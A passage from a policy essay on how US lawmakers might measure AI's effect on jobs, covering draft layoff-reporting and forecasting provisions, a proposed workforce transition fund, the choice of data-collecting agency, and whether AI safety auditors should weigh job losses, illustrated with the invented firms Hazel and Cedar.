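- a statement in federal layoff notices whenever AI was a "substantial factor", with an estimate of its share of the job losses

For the last item, Hazel would have been asked for a percentage that has no single right answer. The draft allowed any good-faith estimate, so Hazel could have written 40% or 100%. That sensibly protects honest employers, but it would make the totals hard to interpret.

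The $6 million budget for experts was also small. It would have paid 20 people $200,000 a year each for only 18 months.

The most promising provision would have required the department to forecast employment in at least 15 occupations two, four and eight years ahead, giving each forecast as a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile. The true figure should fall inside the range about 60% of the time, or for nine occupations out of 15. If it did so for only four, the forecasters were probably too confident. The department would have had to publish the forecasters' scores and compare them with simple benchmarks, such as extending the past trend, a public test that government forecasters rarely face.

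The forecasts would have excluded sudden shocks unrelated to AI, such as recessions, and officials could have adjusted the scores if one occurred. To adjust for a recession, they would have had to decide how many job losses it had caused, which is the same as Hazel's problem but on a national scale.

Warner took another approach in July 2026, when his office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* proposed a National Workforce Transition Fund. The fund would pay for training, grants to employers that keep or redeploy workers, and better federal and state data. A board led by the Labor Secretary and made up equally of employers, unions and government would run it. The framework doesn't include the reporting bill that Warner introduced with Hawley eight months earlier.

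The money would come from a five-year suspension of a tax break for equipment in AI data centres. The break lets a company deduct the whole cost immediately instead of gradually. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that buys $10 billion of servers saves $2.1 billion in tax in the first year, or $420 million a year if it spreads the deduction evenly over five years. Suspending the break would bring in about $1.7 billion more in the first year and $420 million less in each of the next four. The Fund would mostly spend tax revenue that the government would have collected later anyway.

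Each year, the board would publish a plan for the workforce and a report on how well the Fund was working. The report would need an outside check, because the board would be judging its own spending.

### Who should collect the data

The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau are the obvious candidates to collect this data. They already run the relevant surveys and have legal access to many of the records. Federal law makes it a crime for their staff to disclose a company's confidential answers, and companies are more likely to answer honestly if a regulator will never see their answers.

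The Senate bill would weaken that protection. It lets the Labor Department collect the new reports through an existing survey, but it requires the department to publish the underlying data and provides confidentiality procedures only for companies that aren't publicly traded. The department can't keep Hazel's answers secret if it has to publish them, so Congress would have to choose between secrecy and publication, and the better choice depends on the question. Publication works for facts that outsiders can check, such as the number of people laid off at a site, but it works badly for motives because a company that knows its answer will be public has a reason to write zero.

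Statistical agencies are also exposed to political pressure. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the Commissioner of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. Since 19 October 2026 the Census Bureau's survey has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", because of an executive order on terminology. Willison wondered whether the change would affect the answers. It may have little effect, since the question explains the term, but wording can matter a lot. Measured use jumped from about 10% to 18% when the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services.

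A separate office, such as the June draft's research hub, could combine data from several agencies and publish analysis faster than those agencies usually do. But the hub had no power to demand data. It would also have depended on the Labor Secretary for its budget, so it would have been no better protected from politics. Congress could probably protect the leaders of a separate, research-only body from dismissal despite *Slaughter*.

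Whoever collects the data, asking employers for facts would be more useful than asking them for reasons. For unemployment insurance, nearly every employer already sends its state a quarterly record of what it paid each worker. The June draft would have allowed small pilot projects that added job titles to these records. If the Census Bureau linked the titles to its survey answers on AI use, researchers could see whether firms that adopted AI later hired fewer junior staff than similar firms that didn't. Meng and Chen call for this kind of employer-level evidence, with AI use measured before the hiring decision. Such evidence still wouldn't prove causation, but it would come much closer than a checkbox and be much harder for an employer to fake.

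### Whether safety auditors should judge economic effects

Most of the effects that a developer's models have on jobs happen at other companies, so an auditor who can read the developer's internal records would still miss many of them. The records of Cedar, the invented top-tier developer, might show that Hazel processed a million insurance claims with Cedar's model, but they wouldn't show how many people Hazel laid off. Cedar's auditors would also be specialists in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, and few of them would know how to separate the effect of AI on jobs from that of interest rates.

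The FRONTIER Act already makes private auditors (IVOs) consider economic effects in one way, by requiring them to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. An auditor could count as a benefit the wages that customers save by using Cedar's model. It wouldn't count the workers' loss of those wages against the model, because lost pay isn't a catastrophic risk under the bill. If Hazel saved $80 million a year by replacing 1,000 people, the auditor could record an annual benefit of $80 million and no cost.

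Letting auditors count lost jobs as a harm would make the comparison more even, but it would give them a decision that belongs to elected politicians. A model that makes insurance cheaper for millions of people and puts 1,000 claims handlers out of work isn't unsafe in the same sense as one that helps someone make a weapon. Congress could respond to the job losses with retraining or unemployment benefits, while an auditor could only pass or fail the model. It would be simpler to exclude wage savings from the benefits, or to have auditors subtract workers' losses from those savings before counting them.

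The oversight body could still help with work that labour economists can't do. It could require large developers to send usage data to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and have auditors check that the data were complete and that the developer had classified tasks honestly. It would also learn what new models could do before their release. If tests showed that an unreleased model could handle most insurance claims without help, the Bureau could start collecting better data on claims handlers months before Hazel bought it.
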